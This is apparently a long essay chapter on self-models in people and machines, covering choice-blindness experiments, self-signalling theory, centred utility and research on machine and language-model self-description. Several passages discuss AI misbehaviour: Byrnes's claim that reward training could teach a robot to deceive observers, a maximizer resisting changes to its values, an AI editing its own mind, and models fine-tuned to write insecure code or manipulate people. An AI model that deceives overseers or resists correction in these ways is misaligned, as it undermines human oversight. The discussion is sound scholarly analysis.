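People have much richer self-images than robot 17, and use them to explain what they do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested such explanations in a 1977 paper called "Telling More Than We Can Know". In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually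 everyone denied it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that people in this study may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the earlier ones. If so, position affected their choice only by setting the order in which they looked, and those who denied choosing by position were not clearly wrong.

Another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe avoids this problem. Students read a file about a job applicant, judged her in several ways, and said how much details such as her spilling coffee at an interview had influenced them. Because the details varied between files, the researchers could measure their actual influence. Except for judgments of intelligence, the students' reports were mostly inaccurate. They were close to the estimates of other students, who hadn't seen the file, of how such details would affect someone.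 The students seem to have explained their judgments much as an observer would, by relying on general ideas about what influences people.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2005. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the volunteer had rejected, then asked why the volunteer had chosen it. Volunteers noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps, including those they only reported suspecting afterwards. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons that could not have led to the original choice. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

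This effect, called *choice blindness*, also occurs with things other than faces. In 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to compare pairs of jams and teas, then secretly swapped the samples. Customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012, the researchers reversed some of the answers that 160 people had just given in a survey of moral opinions. Of these, 69 per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

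These experiments are good evidence that people can give a convincing reason for a choice without remembering what led to it. They are weaker evidence about how people choose, because a volunteer who forgets why he liked a face may still have had a reason when he picked it. The experiments also do not affect the case for self-locating information, since the customers could all tell that they were the ones doing the tasting.

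A mistaken self-image can also affect what people do next, so it may help explain a person's next choice even if it explains her last one poorly. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces and then had volunteers choose again from the same pairs. After a swap, volunteers became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, seemingly because they inferred from the false result that they liked it.

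### What would settle the dispute

The argument about wiring and belief would be easier to settle if philosophers agreed on what a belief has to do. If a belief must respond to evidence and combine with other information, engineers could test for one by crossing the links between two robots and seeing whether either robot finds the fault, corrects for it, and uses the discovery in other tasks. A robot that passed would have more than wiring. If a robot failed the test but still steered well whenever its links were correct, that would support Cappelen and Dever's claim that action does not require a first-person belief.

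For the other contents, the most informative test would be to remove one and leave the rest of the agent unchanged. An engineer could delete robot 17's description of its planner but keep its record of how often robot 23 does the same thing. If robot 17 still handled every kind of copy and near-copy as well as before, the description would be unnecessary. If it began to confuse copies of its reasoning with coincidences, the description must have helped it tell them apart. The test would not settle whether robot 17 ought to wait at the bridge, because Jeffrey's theory, Savage's theory and functional decision theory have different standards for choosing well.

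Researchers cannot delete a person's self-image so neatly, but they can change part of it before she chooses, as the 2014 experiment did. It is hard to change what she believes about herself without also changing what she believes about the options. A volunteer who thinks he chose a face may look at it longer and come to like it only because of the extra time. A better experiment would give everyone the same time with each face and vary only what they believe they chose.

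## Whether human moral self-understanding fits the expected-utility picture

A volunteer who comes to like a face because he thinks he chose it is judging a photograph by a belief about himself. People also judge their own conduct by such beliefs. Someone may refuse to tell a lie because she would be the liar, or return a lost wallet partly to keep thinking of herself as honest. Expected utility theory seems to have room for both motives, since it allows people to care about anything. But a utility function usually gives one number to each way the world could turn out, and it is not obvious how that number could depend on whose lie it is.

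### Moral deixis

In 2001 Yudkowsky pointed out that people reinterpret some statements of values to apply to themselves. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, she takes him to be recommending that she look out for Sally Smith. Linguists use the term *deixis* for the way words such as "I" change reference depending on who is speaking, and Yudkowsky calls this version *moral deixis*. John has passed on the rule "look out for yourself", which gives each person who adopts it a different goal.

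A name in a statement of values does not always have this effect. If a third person, Pat Fanatic, says his philosophy is to worship the great leader John Doe, all his listeners understand that he means worshipping John Doe, even if they think it is a terrible philosophy.

Yudkowsky exaggerates when he claims that John has literally no way to tell Sally that her philosophy should be to look out for John Doe. Kings have often demanded loyalty to themselves, and their subjects understood them. John can state the demand, but he will find it hard to get Sally to accept it as a principle, because his reason for it, that he is the person at stake, does not apply to her.

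Yudkowsky thinks an AI without moral deixis could agree with its programmers even on decisions about itself. He calls this kind of agreement *unity of will*. Suppose an engineer asks robot 17 how often an untested robot should report to the depot for inspection. If robot 17 would recommend every hour for robot 23, which has the same design and the same short record, it should recommend every hour for itself. Yudkowsky expected thinking in the third person to come naturally to AIs and to be very hard for people, but he was proposing a design and had no such AI to observe.

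He compares moral deixis with the way two people in a room see different things from where they stand. They rarely fight over it, because both are looking at the same objects and more information brings their opinions together. More information would not bring John and Sally together if each puts their own interests first, because they could agree about every fact and still want different things.

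### Two people who must not lie

Many respectable duties have the same structure as moral deixis, though the term can sound like a polite name for selfishness. Suppose A and B each have a duty not to lie, even when a lie would stop the other from lying. If A can stop B from lying only by lying himself, his duty requires him to let B lie, and the same holds for B with the roles reversed.

If two worlds differ only in whether A or B lies, a utility function that guides A correctly has to assign higher utility to the world where only B lies. Guiding B correctly requires the reverse ranking, so no single function over worlds can guide both correctly.

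A utility function over centred worlds, each with one marked individual, does not have this problem. It could assign −10 to a lie by the marked individual and −1 to a lie by anyone else.

| | Only A lies | Only B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A is marked | −10 | −1 |
| B is marked | −1 | −10 |

A and B can both use this function. Each reads the row in which he or she is marked, and each refuses to lie.

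A utility function over plain worlds can still single out A by name. It could assign −10 to any lie by A and −1 to any lie by B, and both people could adopt it, just as Pat's listeners could all worship John Doe. A would then refuse to lie to prevent a lie by B, but B ought to lie whenever this would prevent a lie by A. So the formalism can easily represent partiality to one person. It needs centred worlds only to represent a duty that each person has about their own conduct.

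The numbers also imply more than A may have intended. He will not lie to prevent five lies by other people, because −10 is worse than −5, but he will lie to prevent eleven. Making the penalty enormous would not make his duty absolute. Suppose a small gift is worth 1 to him, a lie is worth −1,000,000, and accepting the gift carries a one-in-two-million chance that he will lose his nerve and lie. The risk lowers his expected utility by only half a unit, so he should accept. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory requires him to accept some such risk however bad he thinks lying is. A person who refuses however small the risk violates the axiom, and no ordinary number represents how she feels about lying.

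With the function in the table, A should lie once today if this would stop him from lying twice tomorrow, since −10 is better than −20. If his duty forbids this too, the function has to single out the present moment as well as the person.

### Consequentializing

Philosophers call this procedure *consequentializing*, because it redescribes a duty as a ranking of consequences. James Dreier argued in 1993 that we can represent more or less any moral view this way if we let each person have her own ranking. Douglas Portmore later proposed a simple method, in which whatever makes an act right or wrong under a theory also affects how good the act's outcome is from the agent's position. If, under a theory, breaking my own promise is worse than failing to prevent someone else from breaking hers, the outcome in which I break mine ranks lower for me. Portmore finds this attractive because he thinks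 what a person has most reason to do depends on which outcome she has most reason to want.

The recipe does not work for every theory. In 2011 Campbell Brown gave the example of theories that allow moral dilemmas. Suppose a theory says that a woman who has made two incompatible promises acts wrongly whichever one she keeps. No ranking can reproduce this verdict, because at least one of her options must rank at the top, and a top-ranked option counts as right.

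Mark Schroeder objects to the idea of a personal ranking itself. People understand what it means for an outcome to be good, or good for someone's health, but "good relative to A" is a technical phrase, and it is unclear why A should aim at what it describes. This is a serious problem for philosophers who want to explain why lying is wrong. It matters less for the question of whether an optimizer could have A's duty, since an engineer can program the table's function into a machine without deciding what "good" means.

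Personal rankings also have a practical drawback, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. Suppose two parents can each spare their own child 5 units of harm or spare the other's child 8, and each counts harm to the other's child half as much. Helping her own child scores 5 and helping the other's scores 4, so each parent helps her own. When both do this, each scores 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. If each helped the other's child instead, each would score 8 + 4 = 12, so both parents do worse by the standard they both accept. If they shared one function that counted the two children equally, each would help the other's child.

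The most common complaint about consequentializing is that it is too easy, which resembles Roko's worry that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. The complaint is only partly fair here. The function in the table comes from the stated duty, not from a record of what A did, so A can fail to maximize it. But we put −10 in A's row because we already knew that he must not lie, so the function does not explain the duty.

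### Williams on integrity

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that something is missing from such calculations. In a 1973 essay, he describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

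A utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, would tell George to take the job. Williams objects to how the utilitarian treats George's opposition to the weapons, and not just to the answer. The utilitarian counts that opposition as one more source of satisfaction, which George should give up if keeping it would lower total welfare. But it is among the commitments around which George has built his life. Williams says that expecting George to set it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice produces the most welfare alienates him from his own actions and attacks his *integrity*. By integrity he means something like being undivided from one's deepest convictions.

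A consequentializer can accommodate George's refusal. Suppose George's ranking assigns −20 to his own work on the weapons and −12 to the zealous man's extra progress. Refusing is then better. If the other man were zealous enough to reach −21, George should take the job. This dependence on the other man's zeal need not conflict with Williams's view, because Williams did not hold that a person's commitments outweigh everything. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought that Jim probably should.

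The remaining disagreement is about how George thinks. His reason for refusing is not that −12 is greater than −20, and he may never have seriously considered taking the job. This would refute expected utility theory if it were meant to describe how people deliberate, but on the as-if reading it is not. A centred utility function can therefore match George's choices, including how he would respond to worse threats, and still leave out why he regards those choices as his own.

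In a later essay, Williams considered the charge that George is self-indulgent and only wants to keep his hands clean. He answered by distinguishing two motives. A generous person gives because someone needs help, while another person gives because he wants to be generous, or to think of himself that way, and his attention is on himself. Williams thought the charge applies only to the second motive. Economists who put self-image into the utility function have mostly modelled that motive.

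### Learning about oneself from one's own choices

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed that a choice can have two kinds of utility. *Outcome utility* comes from what the choice causes. *Diagnostic utility* is the pleasure or pain of what the choice reveals about the person who makes it. *A Response to Prelec* discusses cases where these conflict, such as a former smoker considering just one cigarette. It would be pleasant and do almost no harm, so its outcome utility is positive, but its diagnostic utility is negative because smoking it would be a sign that he has not really quit.

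Another of these cases is a Calvinist tempted by a single pleasant sin. He believes that God has already decided whether to save him, so sinning cannot change his fate, but it would be evidence that he is not saved. If he wants to be saved, Savage's reading of expected utility favours sinning, because the sin cannot affect God's decision, while Jeffrey's favours abstaining. If he wants to *believe* that he is saved, both readings can favour abstaining, because sinning would cause him to lose confidence. A self-image of this second kind is a consequence of the act, so it fits the standard formula without raising the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

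The economists Bénabou and Tirole developed this idea into a general theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (2006). They start from the claim that people often do not know their own motives very well and infer them from their past actions. Someone making a choice therefore considers what each option would suggest about the kind of person she is. In the abstract of the published version, *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011), they describe this as people caring about "who they are".

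### The lost wallet

For example, suppose Ines finds a wallet that is worth 60 to her, and nobody is watching. Being certain that she is honest would be worth 100 to her, and being half certain would be worth 50. Some people are honest and always return wallets. The rest are ordinary and care only about the money and their self-image. Before finding the wallet, Ines thought she was equally likely to be either type.

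If she keeps the wallet, she knows she is not honest, so she gets 60 but no benefit to her self-image. Her payoff from returning it depends on how often ordinary people return it too.

| Ordinary people who return wallets | Belief that one is honest after returning | Value of returning | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Two-thirds | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 0.5 | 50 | 60 |

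If no ordinary person returned wallets, returning one would prove that Ines was honest. This would be worth 100, so ordinary people would start returning them. If they all did, returning one would prove nothing, and they would go back to keeping them. The situation is stable only when ordinary people return wallets with probability 2/3. The belief is then

$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times\tfrac{2}{3}}=0.6$$

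and the two options have the same value.

This calculation assumes that Ines knows an ordinary person might return a wallet in order to feel honest, so she treats returning one as weaker evidence of her own honesty. Bodner and Prelec also consider people who take their good deeds at face value. If Ines were this naive about her motives, returning the wallet would always be worth 100 to her, and she would behave better in this example, returning every wallet she found.

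### Why the agent must be unsure of its own character

The self-image term affects Ines's choice only because she is uncertain whether she is honest or ordinary. If she were certain that she was ordinary, returning the wallet could not change that belief, so her self-image would be worth 0 whatever she did, and she would keep the money. If she were certain that she was honest, returning it would not change her belief either.

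This seems puzzling, since Ines must have motives to choose, and one might expect her to notice them. Bénabou and Tirole's solution is that a person has a sense of how much she cares when she acts, but later partly loses access to that feeling while still remembering what she did. They call this an information loss and argue that without it, talk of "being true to myself" or "keeping my dignity" would make no sense, because she would learn nothing new about herself from her past behaviour.

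In their model, the later self remembers the original motive with probability λ. If we add this to the wallet example, an ordinary person's self-image is worth nothing when she remembers her motive, so a better memory makes returning the wallet less attractive. If λ is 0.2, ordinary people return wallets only a third of the time, and if it is 0.4 or more, they never do. The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that people who remember their motives clearly will behave worse, unless they are honest to begin with.

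Robot 17 would have no use for self-signalling if it could look up its own utility function at any time, since it would be like a person with a λ of 1. So this kind of concern for self-image fits expected utility only for an agent that cannot inspect its own values or later loses the record of them. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people are in that position, but an optimizer need not be.

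### What self-signalling can explain

A person with such a self-image may also avoid information. In the usual theory, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. But Bénabou and Tirole point out that many people refuse even to consider what price they would accept for their children, their friendships or their vote. Considering a price would be evidence that they might sell. The model can therefore explain taboos on thoughts as well as on acts.

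In the model, the belief that one is honest, averaged over both types of people, is 0.5 however often ordinary people return wallets, because whatever confidence some gain, others lose. Yet ordinary people give up a wallet worth 60 two-thirds of the time. As a group, the finders give up money for a better self-image and do not get one, although the wallets' owners benefit. Bénabou and Tirole show that investing in identity always makes a person worse off on average if it only produces pleasant feelings about the future, but can make her better off if believing in herself helps her persevere at something difficult.

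Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, apply similar ideas to rewards for good deeds. A reward makes it harder to tell why someone did the deed, which can discourage people from doing it. Suppose a donor needs a benefit of at least 50 to make up for the time and discomfort of giving blood. Donating for nothing leaves her 60 per cent confident that she is generous, which is worth 60 to her, so she donates. If the clinic starts to pay 5, more people donate for the money, and donating might leave her only 40 per cent confident. That confidence is worth 40, so she would get only 45 in total and stays at home.

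In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people invest most in an identity when they are moderately unsure of it, and the examples given include adolescents, immigrants and new converts. A challenge to a weakly held identity makes people give in, while an effective challenge to a strongly held one can make them fight back. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1969 study by Carlsmith and Gross, in which people who believed they had harmed someone later agreed more readily to do a good deed. The model can explain both giving in and fighting back, but unless we can measure how strongly someone holds an identity before we challenge it, either reaction will seem to confirm the model.

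### Byrnes's Approval Reward

According to self-signalling theory, people learn about themselves by examining their own past actions. Byrnes thinks that moral self-image depends mainly on imagined approval. He calls the mechanism *Approval Reward* and believes it is one of the brain's innate rewards, like the reward for eating when hungry. It is strongest when someone we like or admire is paying attention to us and seems pleased, and it generalizes to situations where we only imagine what that person would think. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) says that it probably operates thousands of times a day and that it makes people proud of following a norm even when nobody is watching.

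Byrnes thinks simple rewards for good behaviour would not have the same effect. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, he expects the robot would learn something like a desire for others to notice it following the rule, which it could satisfy by deceiving them. A person who takes pride in following rules wants to be a rule-follower, and would not be satisfied if others only believed it by mistake.

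Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, illustrates the difference with a man called Alex, who greatly admires Hugh and would love his approval. Hugh values honesty, so Alex could win his approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan now feels bad, even though the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes allows that Alex might go ahead anyway if other considerations outweighed this one.

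Suppose Hugh's approval is worth 10 to Alex, and the effort of earning it honestly subtracts 4. If Alex cared only about Hugh's future opinion and could not get caught, he would choose the trick, which scores 10, over honesty, which scores 6. If thinking of the trick also feels bad enough to subtract 8, the trick scores only 2 and he chooses honesty.

As far as Byrnes can tell, Approval Reward cannot fit into the usual frameworks for utility maximizers and still have the effects we see in people. The example shows part of the difficulty. By the time Alex compares the plans, he has already thought of the trick. A consistent maximizer would ignore the unpleasantness of that thought because it has already happened, and the trick would score 10 again. To change its choice, we would have to attach the penalty to carrying out the trick, which creates a duty not to deceive in the same form as A's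 duty not to lie. A centred utility function can therefore reproduce Alex's choice, but it leaves out the imagined Hugh, who is the reason for the penalty.

If Alex came to admire somebody ruthless, he might feel proud of deceiving people. A maximizer with a fixed penalty for deception would try to prevent a similar change in itself, because a future self without the penalty would deceive more. Byrnes uses this contrast to explain why theories of rational agents often seem alien to ordinary people, and why ordinary people often seem alien from the standpoint of those theories.

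### Where the two sets of intuitions clash

People generally think it normal for their values to change as they grow older, and may look forward to it. A maximizer with a fixed goal would resist such a change. Byrnes attributes the difference to the source of preferences about one's own desires. A typical maximizer prefers to want something because wanting it leads to getting it. People, he thinks, mostly see a desire as good if their friends and idols would admire it.

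This would also help explain why people disown desires such as the smoker's craving. A maximizer that valued two things could divide its time between them. If each extra unit of either was worth less than the last, it would have no reason to get rid of one desire in favour of the other.

Long-term plans provide another contrast. Byrnes thinks a woman saving to buy a car in three months is usually enjoying herself already, because she is proud of saving and perhaps tells her friends about it, even though she seems to be giving something up for a later reward. He adds that people tend to distrust anyone who follows an unusual plan purely for its distant results. When someone says he took a well-paid job to give the money away, many listeners assume he really wanted the money or the status.

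The other clashes concern how people treat one another. Most people find it natural to drop a plan to help someone if that person dislikes it. They expect their neighbours to follow social norms without constant supervision, and they find it strange to regard other people as machinery to exploit. Byrnes thinks an agent without Approval Reward would have none of these attitudes by default.

Byrnes supports these explanations mostly with everyday examples, some of which could plausibly be explained in other ways. A woman might save for a car because she vividly imagines driving it, and people might welcome a change in their values because they expect to know more when they are older. An agent that is uncertain about what is valuable has an ordinary reason to let its goals change as it learns, so openness to change does not by itself show that approval is involved.

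### Whether an agent could game its own pride

If imagined approval is rewarding, a person could try to get it with less effort by imagining someone easier to please. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay reported doing this. The reader, who had been selfless to a degree they called pathological, replaced an abstract judge with a fictional character of their own choosing. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. They also said that the deaths of loved ones no longer affected them much, and described the result of the change as a mess but not a failure.

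Another reader thought people's approval systems are fairly safe because people cannot edit their own minds and find it hard to fool others for long, but worried that a powerful AI could do both. Byrnes replied that he was also very concerned about this and did not know whether Approval Reward would work in such an AI.

A related problem affects even people who are not trying to cheat. As a reader of the 2026 essay pointed out, nothing corrects imagined approval when it drifts from what is good. If Alex has misunderstood Hugh, he may feel proud of something Hugh would hate. Byrnes answered that he was studying a kind of motivation that some people have, not offering a plan for building safe AI. He believes people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are sure that those they care about most will despise them for it. If he is right, pride can survive justified criticism for the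 same reason it can survive social pressure.

Self-signalling is harder to manipulate in this way, because a person's beliefs about herself have to fit what she remembers doing. Ines cannot make herself honest by imagining a more lenient judge. She could still manipulate her self-image by forgetting that she kept the wallet, or by telling herself that its owner was rich.

### Pride in sixteen countries

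If pride tracks approval, people should feel proudest of whatever others value most. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues tested this in a 2017 study of 2,085 people in 16 countries on four continents. Some participants rated how favourably they would view another person for each of 25 acts and traits, such as generosity, and others rated how proud they would feel if the act or trait were their own.

The two sets of ratings matched closely. The correlation between pride and the opinions of people in the same country averaged 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation with the opinions of people in other countries averaged 0.75. Other pleasant emotions that often accompany pride did not match the audience's opinions in the same way. A year later, the researchers reported similar results from ten small-scale societies.

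This is good evidence that pride correlates with what other people value. It is weaker evidence that people feel proud *because* they imagine an audience. If almost everyone values generosity, people will be proud of being generous and will admire it in others, whether or not they think about what others would say. The high match with foreign audiences fits this explanation well, since few participants can have been imagining strangers on another continent. Studying people whose values differ sharply from those of the people around them would help show whether pride follows a person's own values or other people's.

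### Cheating a little

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In one experiment, students tried to find pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and some could exaggerate their scores for money without anyone checking. Beforehand, some students wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, the students who had recalled the commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer problems than those who had listed books. The researchers concluded that the reminder had drawn the students' attention to their moral standards and made it harder to cheat with a clear conscience.

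Later experiments did not reproduce the result. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and colleagues reported 25 attempts to repeat the experiment in different laboratories, with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories, people who could cheat reported solving 0.11 *more* problems after recalling the commandments, a difference small enough to be chance. This is strong evidence that this reminder has little or no effect. It doesn't show that people don't care about being honest, because a list of commandments may be a poor way to make students think about themselves.

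Better evidence comes from experiments in which people roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. After comparing possible explanations, the researchers concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

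Another large experiment resembles the story of Ines. In a study published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. About 40 per cent of recipients tried to return a wallet with no money in it, and 51 per cent tried to return one containing about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also used wallets containing about $94, 72 per cent of recipients tried to return them.

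The simple model of Ines implies the reverse. If the wallet were worth 80 instead of 60, ordinary people would return it only a quarter of the time. To fit the experiment, her self-image has to be worth more to her when the wallet contains more money. If her self-image were worth 150 when the wallet was worth 80, ordinary people would return it seven-eighths of the time. This adjustment would be suspicious without other evidence, but Cohn and colleagues also surveyed people, who said that failing to return a wallet felt more like stealing when it contained more money. The experiment therefore suggests that people's aversion to seeing themselves as thieves affects their behaviour, although concern for the owner may explain some of the effect.

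### Being honest and believing that one is

None of these experiments shows whether people want to be honest or to believe that they are. Suppose Ines could keep the wallet and take a pill that would make her remember returning it. If she cares only about the money and her self-image, she should do so, because she would get 60 from the money and 60 from her belief, compared with 60 for returning the wallet. If she has a duty like A's, the pill is useless, because she would still have kept the money. If she is like Alex, the plan would repel her as soon as she imagined what someone she admires would think of it.

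Expected utility theory can represent Ines in the first two cases, with a different addition for each. If she wants to believe something about herself, the outcomes must include what she will think of herself, and she must not fully know what she is like. If she has a duty, her utility function must be centred, meaning that it picks out which person she is, and perhaps also which moment is now. Ordinary expected utility theory cannot represent the duty if it is absolute. For someone like Alex, the theory can describe the choice, but explaining it requires knowing whose approval he imagines and how that could change.

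People sometimes choose not to find out how their actions affect others. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let participants either take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger with $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants did not know which option was better for the stranger but could click a button to find out for free, and 44 per cent chose not to. Those participants do not seem to have cared simply about how much the stranger received, because then they would have wanted to know. They may have wanted to avoid evidence that they were selfish, though laziness or a wish to avoid pressure could also explain their choice.

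A test that follows more directly from Bénabou and Tirole's model would vary what people expect to remember. Researchers could ask participants to write down their reasons before deciding whether to return some money. They would tell some participants that in a month they will receive a record of only their decision, and others that the record will also include their reasons. If people act to persuade their later selves, those who expect to see only the decision should return the money more often. If they act from duty, the record should make no difference.

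## Whether machines form self-models, and whether these resemble ours

Experiments on people cannot show which parts of a self-image an optimizer would develop by itself, because every participant grew up among people who talk about themselves. With machines, researchers can compare systems that learned only from their own movements or games with systems that learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

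### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that had to find out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It worked as follows:

1. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. It generated 15 candidate models of its body, each a simulated arrangement of limbs that might explain the recording.
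3. It searched for a movement about which the candidates disagreed as much as possible, made that movement, and used the result to improve them.
4. After 16 rounds, it took the most accurate model and used it to plan a way of walking.

A robot can find a fault in itself with fewer tests if it chooses tests for which its candidate explanations predict different results. Suppose robot 17 hits a kerb and starts to veer left, and the two candidate explanations are a bent wheel and a weak motor. Both predict the same veer when the robot is empty, so driving around empty won't distinguish them. With a heavy parcel, a weak motor should make the veer much worse and a bent wheel should not, so the robot should test itself with a heavy parcel.

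The four-legged robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs, while two versions that moved at random found it in 7 and 8. The researchers took the model from the run whose candidate models agreed best, and the robot used it to plan a way of walking. The real robot moved forward, though not exactly as far as the model predicted. The researchers then removed part of a leg. The robot repeated the process and estimated the leg's new length with an average error of about 2 centimetres, compared with 4.5 to 5.6 for the random versions. It then planned a different way of walking.

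A useful self-model can therefore arise without any human text. But the robot's model of its body was wrong in more than half the runs, and the researchers had supplied a lot, including the simulated limbs, the goal of walking, and the assumption that the sensor readings were about the robot itself. The experiment also does not show that the self-model was necessary, since other robots have recovered from damage by plain trial and error, though this can take hundreds or thousands of physical attempts. So the result supports a modest version of the view that an embedded optimizer must model itself, namely that a self-model mainly saves time and wear.

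### Networks that predict their own activity

A neural network has layers of simple units, and each unit's output is a number called its *activation*. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own activations. Training reduced the total penalty

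$$\mathcal{L}=w_cL_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i-a_i)^2$$

Here $L_c$ is the penalty for classifying badly, $a_i$ is the activation of one of the $n$ chosen units, and $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set how much each task matters.

A network can reduce the last term by predicting its activations better or by making them easier to predict. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for half the images and 10 for the rest. If the network always predicts 5, its squared error is 25. If it changes the unit so that the activations are 4 and 6, the same prediction has a squared error of 1.

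Premakumar and colleagues found that the networks did become simpler. The connections into their final layer varied less in strength, and a more theoretical measure of complexity also fell, usually further when self-prediction was given more weight in training. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, although it rose a little for film reviews. The smallest digit-recognition networks failed to learn the digits properly when self-prediction was given too much weight.

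The networks are a little like Velleman's agent, who makes himself easier to predict by doing what he expects to do. But they did not use their predictions to classify anything, so the experiment does not show that a self-model helps a system steer. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks would also be easier for others to predict, and so better at cooperating, but they did not test this. They cite earlier work in which agents that modeled their own attention did a little better when working alone and much better when they had to cooperate.

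*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) combines the idea of a network predicting itself with the four-legged robot's method of experimenting on itself. The network learns from deliberate changes to its own structure and predicts how they affect what it can do. Robot 17 would do something similar if it predicted which routes it could still plan after losing part of its planner. Predicting the effects of such changes is closer to what an embedded agent needs than predicting its present activations. Hibbard's agent, for example, has to judge upgrades and damage.

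### Programs that learned games from scratch

Game-playing programs are much stronger optimizers than the four-legged robot. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with random settings and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without human games to copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, points out that such networks cannot have gotten their agency by imitating people, since they have never encountered any.

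AlphaZero has a small self-model. Its network assigns a probability to each possible move, and a search uses these probabilities to select which lines of play to examine. Training then adjusts the probabilities to match the moves the search favours. The network thus learns to predict the program's own choices, and the program uses these predictions when it chooses, much as Meulemans and colleagues' limited planners do.

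This self-model is not much like a person's. The program uses the same predictions for its opponent's moves, and its self-locating information is built in, because the network always receives the board from the side of the player whose turn it is. The design does not require the network to represent anything else about itself. It may still have learned more, such as which kinds of position it tends to misjudge, but researchers would have to study its activations directly to find out. Even if it has learned nothing more, that would be little evidence about embedded optimizers, because moves in Go, like those in Pacman, cannot affect the computer that chooses them.

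### Whether language models can describe what they learned to do

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues, and developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. Its training text contains so many descriptions of people and AI systems that an accurate self-description proves very little about whether it has a self-model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (a type of network) only because it learned to do so in training.

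In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a way around this problem. They trained models to behave in a particular way without describing the behaviour, then asked the models what they were like. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these tests on publicly available models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. One model learned to prefer risky bets, another learned to write insecure code, and others learned to play a game in which they had to get a person to say a secret word without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

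| What the model learned | Accurate self-descriptions |
|---|---|
| To prefer risky bets | 100% |
| To write insecure code | 85% |
| To get someone to say "ring" | 66% |
| To get someone to say "spring" | 56% |

These rates come from a very small adjustment to one layer of each model. Much larger adjustments gave similar rates, except that the last rate rose to 68 per cent.

Bozoukov and colleagues' other results suggest a less impressive explanation. They produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activations. This addition could make a model both choose the riskier bet and answer "risk" when asked about itself, even if the model had no representation of how it bets. One way to check would be to ask the model about other people. If it also started to describe them as fond of risk, its answer about itself would not be self-knowledge.

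The self-descriptions also did not draw on any general ability. The list of numbers for insecure code had almost nothing in common with the list for risky bets, and using either list in the other task produced accurate self-descriptions only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. A person's self-concept is more unified, since someone who thinks of herself as reckless may expect to be reckless with money, cars and promises.

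A stricter test is to compare a model with an outsider who has the same information, such as a dispatcher who has studied robot 17's records. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is better evidence that the models used something an outsider lacked. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that such training might create a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability the models already had.

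### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models notice changes to their own activations. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers that represented dust. He then told the model he might inject a thought into its network, added those numbers to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought, without yet having mentioned the word, and then identify the thought correctly.

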